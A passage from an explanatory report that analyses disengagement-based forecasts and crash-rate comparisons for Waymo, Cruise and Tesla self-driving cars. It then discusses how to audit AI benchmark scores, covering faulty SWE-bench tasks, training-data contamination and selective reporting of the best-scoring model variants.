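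The forecaster also has to decide what the human level is, since people driving their own cars do not have disengagements. The RAND figures imply about 530,000 miles per reported crash and 92 million miles per death. Treating every disengagement as a crash is far too harsh, however. Google's first report implies only one simulated contact for every 26 disengagements. These choices lead to the following dates:

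| Assumption about the human level | Date if the distance doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| One disengagement in 26 is a crash, and crashes become as rare as human ones | 2019 | 2020 |
| Disengagements become as rare as human crashes | 2024 | 2028 |
| Disengagements become as rare as deaths in human driving | 2031 | 2042 |

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, which matches the date in the top row. The match is mostly luck, because the ratio of 26 to one came from simulations of 2015 cars, and nobody outside Waymo knew whether it still held. A forecaster could have used the same data to defend any of the six dates, which span 23 years.

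Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled about every 19 months between 2016 and 2020, but the trend then broke. A forecaster who updated the trend line every year would have been most confident in it just before that happened. If the trend had continued, the figure for 2023 would have been roughly 112,000 miles, but it was 17,311.

Statisticians made more careful forecasts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data. These models assume that a program contains faults that cause failures at random, and that engineers try to fix each fault after it causes a failure, so failures become rarer. The models use the distances between past failures to estimate the distance to the next one.

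The researchers ran eight models, compared each model's past predictions with what had happened next, and used the errors to correct it. Before correction, most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Afterwards, the four that agreed best gave a median distance to the next disengagement of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. At a constant failure rate, that corresponds to an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles, in line with Waymo's published figure for 2018.

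The models could describe the present and help a company plan its next few months of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warned against using them to decide whether a car was safe, for two reasons. First, safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck, so the counts can be too high or too low. Second, even when the overall trend is improving, the latest software update could make the car much worse, and the model would go on predicting progress until the next failure came early.

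A later analysis shows how uncertain the slope of such a trend can be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) examined 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox reported between 2017 and 2019. It estimated the factor by which each company's disengagements per mile changed each month. It also calculated the ratio of the scatter around the trend to the scatter expected from chance alone, which should be close to 1. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony.ai.

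A ratio of 2.03 means that the uncertainty in Waymo's trend was about 1.4 times as large as the simplest formula gives. This matters because small differences in slope can change the forecast date by years. A doubling every 12 months means the disengagement rate falls 5.6 percent a month, and a doubling every 22 months means it falls 3.1 percent. In the last row of the table above, that difference changes the date by 11 years.

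### Promises from company leaders

Company leaders also made forecasts, often without stating a method. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said he aimed to have the technology ready before his 11-year-old son needed a driving licence. The boy turned 16 around 2020, when the only public driverless service was in part of the Phoenix area.

By June 2019, Urmson was running Aurora and had become more cautious. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reported that he expected a small deployment of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and 30 to 50 years before they were everywhere. The five-year forecast proved about right, but he did not base it on Aurora's disengagement rate, which was then among the worst of the well-funded developers. Aurora later switched from cars to trucks.

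Waymo expanded much more slowly than its vehicle deals implied. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had about 2,000 vehicles, according to Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. The deals did not commit Waymo to buying that many, but they show that in the year when it had the best rate in California, it wanted the option of a fleet of tens of thousands.

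Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, was misled by a demonstration. Strange Cosmos quotes an October 2025 interview in which Karpathy recalled that a flawless ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014 made him think the product was very close. Waymo took six more years to open a public service, and did so in an easier place. Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability takes as much work as going from 90 to 99 percent.

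Each added nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, which takes about 3.3 doublings of the distance between them. METR estimated that this distance doubled every 20 months for Tesla, and at that rate one nine would take five and a half years. Karpathy remembered Tesla gaining two or three nines in about five years, though he was not sure of the number. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both imply that an impressive demonstration can come many years before a usable product.

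### What a driverless service needed besides few disengagements

A company needed to handle events too rare to appear in its test filings. The October 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, and it came after more than five million miles of driving. If such a crash happens once in five million miles, the 863,111 test miles behind Cruise's 2022 rate had only about a 16 percent chance of including one. A fleet of hundreds of cars running day and night drives that far in weeks.

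Once nobody is in the driver's seat, the car also has to do something safe when it fails. A low disengagement rate shows that a car seldom needs this fallback, but not whether the fallback works. Templeton explained that a disengagement in a driverless car can only be a stop order from remote staff or a notice of software failure, and that the car would typically stop quickly. Stopping is right in some places but dangerous in others, such as a fast lane or a railway crossing. Cruise's software had the opposite problem and moved when it should have stayed still.

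Driverless cars still get help from people, which companies have to organise at scale. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to CPUC data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is 4.9 stops per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. The rate had not changed since the previous quarter, so the work grows in proportion to the miles driven.

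Karpathy argued that companies had moved the human driver out of sight rather than removed the need for one, though he admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system worked. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disputes that description. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo's remote staff give context to the software, and the car can reject their guidance and stay safely where it is. The newsletter contrasted this with Baidu and WeRide in China, whose staff can drive the cars remotely. Both arrangements cost money, but a car that relies on remote driving also becomes dangerous if the connection drops.

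Some companies whose cars drove tolerably well stopped because of cost. Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, said in June 2024 that the economics of a robotaxi business made "no financial sense" (Applied Intuition, *Dr. Edwin Olson Talks Putting Profit First and Winning in Local Markets*, 2024). He said the equipment and engineers were very expensive, and the service had to compete with human drivers in cheap cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Argo AI, which had managed one disengagement every 10,519 miles in 2020, closed. Apple ended its car project after reporting one disengagement every 142 miles for 2023, almost the same as in 2020.

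Waymo has kept growing, but Hubbard's figures suggest that its costs remain high. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9 percent of those miles had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Hubbard suggested that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that Waymo may still have been recovering from a pause in freeway service. Disengagement rates don't show the share of empty miles because they count empty and paid miles the same way.

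Finally, a company needed regulators to believe what it told them. Waymo needed a series of approvals over four years to sell driverless rides in San Francisco, and Cruise lost the same right because of a single bad week. An investor could not have predicted from counts of past failures how Cruise's staff would behave in a meeting with the DMV. Cruise's narrow reading of the reporting rule and its refusal to explain the term "qualifying" disengagements may have been a hint, but it is easy to overstate that in hindsight.

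### Waymo's "false summit" and Tesla's approach

The industry still disagrees about whether needing few takeovers under supervision is a step towards driving unsupervised. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called improving a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one "a false summit," a lower peak with the real one still far above. The post did not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* pointed out that Tesla was attempting exactly this.

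One part of Waymo's argument is that supervised miles can't show how the software would handle some situations, because the person watching makes small corrections that prevent those situations from developing. The Cruise crash fits this argument well. But Waymo also tested with safety drivers for years, so the argument can only show that supervised testing is insufficient, not that developers should skip it.

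Waymo and Tesla also design their systems differently. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and it uses detailed maps. A separate safety system checks every path the driving software proposes. Tesla relies on cameras and an "end-to-end" neural network, which turns raw images directly into steering and braking. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at.

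Axios remarked that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect its lead, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove there is a faster way. Tesla's progress gives that possibility some support. Its ride service began in June 2025 with only 10 to 12 supervised cars. Late that year, Strange Cosmos wrote that Tesla's approach had not worked and that its pilot service had no technical purpose. By December 2026, Tesla was running two-seat Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas, and planned to start in Miami on 10 December. A company that began with driver assistance can evidently reach driverless operation, but Tesla has released too little information to establish whether it has done so as safely as Waymo.

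The two services now compare as follows:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | at least 3,600 | more than 1,300 |
| Where it operates | 14 US cities | mostly Texas and Florida |
| Automated miles | 271.3 million, all driverless, by the end of June 2026 | 10 million by December 2026, with an unknown share supervised |

The number of cities comes from Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas at about the same time and reproduced Bloomberg's estimates of each area's fleet, since Waymo does not publish those fleet sizes. The largest were more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The minimums for all the areas add up to the 3,600 cars. Tesla's fleet size comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on sightings by the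 public.

Kothari noted that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million automated miles, while Tesla passed that mark in about a year and a half. The comparison overstates Tesla's progress, because Waymo was developing the technology from scratch during those years, while Tesla had sold driver assistance for a decade before its first robotaxi ride. In California alone, Waymo's cars now drive 10 million miles about every four weeks. They gave 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

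## Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers

Once a company runs enough driverless cars, researchers can count crashes instead of predicting them from disengagements. They divide the crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for people driving in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did this for Waymo in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Some steps in the calculation depended on the researchers' judgment.

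### The federal crash reports

The crash data come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly for finding defects and enforcing recalls, but they are the only national data on crashes involving self-driving cars, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

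Until 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. One company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and they leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. A raw comparison would therefore compare a robotaxi's scratches with a person's serious collisions. Since June 2025 the order has had damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, so a fall in reports after that date could be due to the rule change alone.

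### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. For example, General Motors filed its own copy of each Cruise report. Removing the updates and duplicates left 977 incidents.

The researchers then dropped 239 incidents because a person was driving, the car was not on a public road, or they didn't consider the event a crash, such as when a parking gate's arm came down on the car. They also dropped two incidents that had no usable description, which left 736.

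For each of these, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. The answer was always yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They kept the 159 "yes" and "maybe" crashes, 22 percent of the total. Waymo's cars had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation.

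This decision affects the result more than any other. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the same 50 million driverless miles. IIHS published the middle result, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
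| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first rule is unfair to Waymo because it includes bumps that no driver would report. The last is too generous because people do report some borderline crashes.

To check their count, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports and found them in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the "no" crashes. They concluded that their count was probably too high, if anything. But the "no" group is so large that these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave it with roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers.

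### Matching the miles and the human rate

Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year. For human drivers, the researchers took police-reported crashes from state databases and mileage from federal estimates, both for the urban areas where Waymo operated. They left out interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

They also had to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage includes the miles of both cars, so the crash count has to include both cars too. A robotaxi usually collides with a vehicle from outside its fleet, so each crash usually adds only one vehicle to the fleet's count. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure as the human baseline would make a robotaxi look nearly 1.8 times worse than it is.

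Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 percent.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo per million | Humans per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
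| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin result depends on just two crashes, and with one fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been about half the human rate. The 95 percent interval runs from 87 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many, so the data can't show whether Waymo or human drivers were safer. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles there, and its own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes.

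The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. The Phoenix result may overstate it, because Arizona drivers have to report crashes with as little as $300 of damage, which raises the human rate.

Results for particular kinds of crash are less certain because the counts are small. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 percent lower to 3.7 times as high.

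The study was also not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Nearly all of the crash descriptions from the companies had some details removed.

### Why Waymo reports a larger reduction

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The 68 percent reduction IIHS found is smaller mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81 percent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

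The two analyses reach that similar percentage from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, to December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts more of its own crashes than IIHS does because it includes every crash in which someone was reportedly hurt, while IIHS left out those it thought nobody would report to the police. Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is also higher, because it adds back the 32 percent of human injury crashes that it assumes police never hear about and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its estimate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimate for the wider urban area is 1.27. Adding back unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about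 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from location.

Weighting by location is fairer than using a citywide average, but the correction for unreported crashes is less certain. It is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share of crashes that go unreported may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo would have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The correction has a bigger effect on the number of crashes avoided. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, subtracted its own 182 or so, and assumed that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. Without the correction, the difference would be about 514 crashes.

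The 95 percent figure is based on about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo checks these cases against police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count may rise. Six such crashes would still be about 90 percent fewer than the human figure.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because they have nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show a similar reduction. This is a good answer for the risk per mile, but a passenger comparing a Waymo ride with driving might also care about the extra miles a robotaxi drives to reach its riders. If nearly half of Waymo's miles everywhere had no passenger, as in California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo would have about 66 percent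 fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than human drivers have per mile, compared with 82 percent fewer when all its miles are counted.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which have newer safety features.

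### Companies that do not publish their mileage

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. It found 41 police-reportable crashes for Cruise's driverless cars but did not have enough mileage data to calculate a rate. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while the other companies published none or too little to use, so the researchers want NHTSA to collect it.

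The percentage of a company's crashes that are serious doesn't show how often it has serious crashes. The researchers judged 35 percent of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have had more serious crashes per mile, or it may have had fewer minor ones, which would raise the percentage even though fewer crashes is an improvement.

### Tesla's robotaxi claim

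In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim includes no human baseline, and "notable" has no standard meaning, so Tesla decides which incidents count.

If "notable" means any crash a person would report to the police, human drivers would have about 1.3 such crashes in 380,000 miles at the rate IIHS found for Austin. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 27 percent chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore too short to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, even on this favourable reading.

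By the end of September, Tesla's driverless total had grown to nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles), according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes over that distance, so having none would be strong evidence of a lower crash rate. The July claim covers less than a fifth of that distance. To support a comparison like the one for Waymo, Tesla would also need to publish its driverless miles by city.

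### Tesla's driver-assistance figures

Tesla publishes much more about "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)," the Level 2 system in its customers' cars. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one every 660,000 miles, which would mean that cars using the system travel eight times as far between major collisions.

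*Article 39*, Tesla's submission to European regulators, clearly defines the collisions it covers. A major collision sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds without setting off a restraint. Tesla counts a collision against the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before it. The cars record these events themselves, and Tesla audited the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

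The submission also shows why the mileage has to be split by type of road. These are the North American figures for January to October 2025, comparing the system with people driving Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar safety features:

| Road | System's share of miles | Manual share of miles | Major collisions per million miles, system | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
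|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% fewer |

With all roads combined, the system has 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. But owners use it more on highways, where all drivers have fewer crashes per mile. If the system's miles had the same mix of roads as the manual miles, the reduction would be 48 percent.

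The US average is the weakest of Tesla's baselines. Tesla says it used federal mileage data and an estimate of how many vehicles were in crashes where at least one passenger car had to be towed. That estimate includes many vehicles whose airbags never deployed. Tesla had no separate national rates for highways and other roads, so it estimated them using the proportions from its own manually driven cars. It estimated minor collisions in a similar way. It acknowledges that such assumptions could raise or lower the average.

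Waymo's human baseline suggests that Tesla's US average overstates how often human drivers crash. Waymo estimates that on city streets, a human-driven car's own airbags deploy about once every 940,000 miles. Tesla's average includes highways, where crashes are less frequent, so it should show more miles between crashes than Waymo's estimate, but it shows fewer. Tesla also counts crashes in which restraints other than airbags deploy, which may explain part of the gap.

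The age of the cars matters too. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called an earlier version of Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and objected that the average American car is more than 12 years old. A new car may crash less whether or not software is driving it. The comparison with manually driven Teslas largely answers this objection, and it still favours the system.

But owners choose when to switch the system on. If drivers prefer to handle heavy rain themselves, the manual figures will include more of the dangerous miles. Tesla calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable" on its public website, but it told the regulators that it could not account for weather, traffic or time of day, and that its results were associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

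Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and an attentive driver together, so the figures should not be ranked against Waymo's driverless rate.

### What crash rates miss

Crash rates are available only after deployment, and they can be slow to calculate. The IIHS study appeared about 19 months after the last crash it included, and by then Waymo had driven more than five times the distance studied. The researchers called their method of reading every crash description "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Waymo's rates also combine many software versions, which can hide a new version that is worse.

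Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically meaningful result on fatal crashes, as expected from RAND's mileage calculation. The few deaths that occur can also be hard to attribute. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. In Miami Beach a month earlier, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

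Neither city is in Waymo's published comparison yet. If they were, such crashes would count, because Waymo includes any crash involving contact with its car, regardless of fault, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved. The human rate follows the same rule, so the comparison is fair over hundreds of crashes. But with only two or three deaths, one such crash could decide the result.

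Crash rates omit the many failures that never become crashes. They include a robotaxi that blocks a road only if something hits it, and they never include a stranded passenger. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo's cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully installed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the incidents behind that recall did not increase its crash rate.

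## Auditing an AI benchmark score

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI, which had created the benchmark, then stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that many of the unsolved tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

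SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a problem that people had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the patch has to pass all of them. Every model attempts the same 500 tasks, so no model can score higher by getting easier tasks, as a self-driving car can by driving easier miles. An auditor still has to check the scorer, the tasks and the way the developer ran the test.

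### What the scorer accepts as success

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a project may reject working code for other reasons. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was acceptable without changes.

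Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had an error in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. The sample is small, so by the rule of three the true acceptance rate could have been as high as 20 percent.

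A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

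METR's counts imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, on average, and that the maintainers would have accepted their work on about 21 percent. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by the human rate of 68 percent. That raises the average to a little over 30 percent, which is still 24 points below the test pass rate.

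The 68 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The automatic score therefore overstated the share of acceptable work, though it is hard to say by exactly how much.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, while human developers revise their code after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but it called the evidence for this weak. Among models that led the benchmark at release, the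 difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks a benchmark can contain. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that tasks a program can score tend to be less open-ended and need fewer value judgments than real work.

### Faulty tasks and the ceiling

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

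- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description did not specify. In one, they looked for a function called "get_annotation," so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.
- Seven tasks had other faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, and the record of 80.9 percent was already close to it. A model with that record score could have solved 97 percent of the other tasks, so slow progress near the ceiling does not show that models have stopped improving.

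The METR study found less evidence of unfair tests than this audit did, but the two measured different things. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch worth accepting. With so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19 percent. OpenAI looked only at the hardest tasks and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad.

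OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those tasks could have the opposite fault, with tests loose enough to accept wrong code. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests, because the patches did not fix the problem or broke something else.

### Whether the model had seen the answers

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named "edit_only," which the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added this setting around version 4.1. That information was in the project's public release notes, which the model had evidently seen in training.

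This problem is called contamination. OpenAI looked for more of it by having another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models being questioned reproduced the human fix or details of the description word for word. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

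OpenAI had a possible motive for dropping the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, according to METR. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and published transcripts that others can check.

The transcripts show that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added, and OpenAI gave no figure. If a model that scored 80.9 percent had solved 31 of the faulty tasks from memory, it would have solved 89 percent of the sound ones instead of 97. To measure the effect directly, an auditor would need new tasks of similar difficulty, written after the model's training ended. If the model does much worse on them, it probably relied on memory for its old score.

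Answers can also leak during a test. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent had internet access and several times found the fix a human had written on the website that hosted the project. METR excluded those runs. An auditor should therefore ask what the model could look up, as well as when its training data ended.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI also argues for having experts write tasks privately and trained people grade them, although this costs much more.

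### How many versions the developer tried

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one, and publishes only the best score. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A 500-task benchmark would produce about that much spread if each variant had an independent 70 percent chance of solving each task, since √(0.7 × 0.3/500) is about 0.02.

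If the scores follow a normal distribution, any one variant has a 6.7 percent chance of landing 3 points or more above the true level. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933^10, or 50 percent. So half the time, the best of the ten will look at least 3 points better than it is. The average gain grows with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Expected best score, in points above the true level |
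|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

This 3-point gain comes from luck alone, and it equals half the six-month improvement on SWE-bench Verified. If the developer retests the winning variant, its expected score falls back to the true level.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually genuine. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and roughly half of that lead will remain on a second test.

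The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

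The researchers simulated the effect and found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They then submitted several variants of their own to the real leaderboard and found that even a few gave a large advantage, including when the underlying models were identical.

By the same arithmetic as above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Some of that variation could reflect real differences in how much voters liked each variant. If so, a company that releases the highest-scoring variant gives its users a model that voters prefer, but its published score will still be too high.

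*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes two more of the study's findings. The site showed voters companies' closed models more often than openly available ones, and it removed fewer of the closed models. Those companies therefore collected more data on what Arena voters ask and like, which they could use to tune their models to the leaderboard. The paper concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users rather than how well a model does long and consequential work.

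For any published score, an auditor should ask how many versions the developer tested, whether it published all the results, and whether the public can use the exact version that earned the score. The self-driving companies that filmed only their best drives also did not answer the first two questions.

### Tools, attempts and computing budget

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, edit files and try again. The same model can score differently with another scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts.

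METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an outside evaluator handles these choices. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes any spurious failures there. It then runs the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks, so it can't tune the scaffold to the tasks used for the score. The agent attempts each task six times independently, within a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards, METR checks whether the token limit was high enough.

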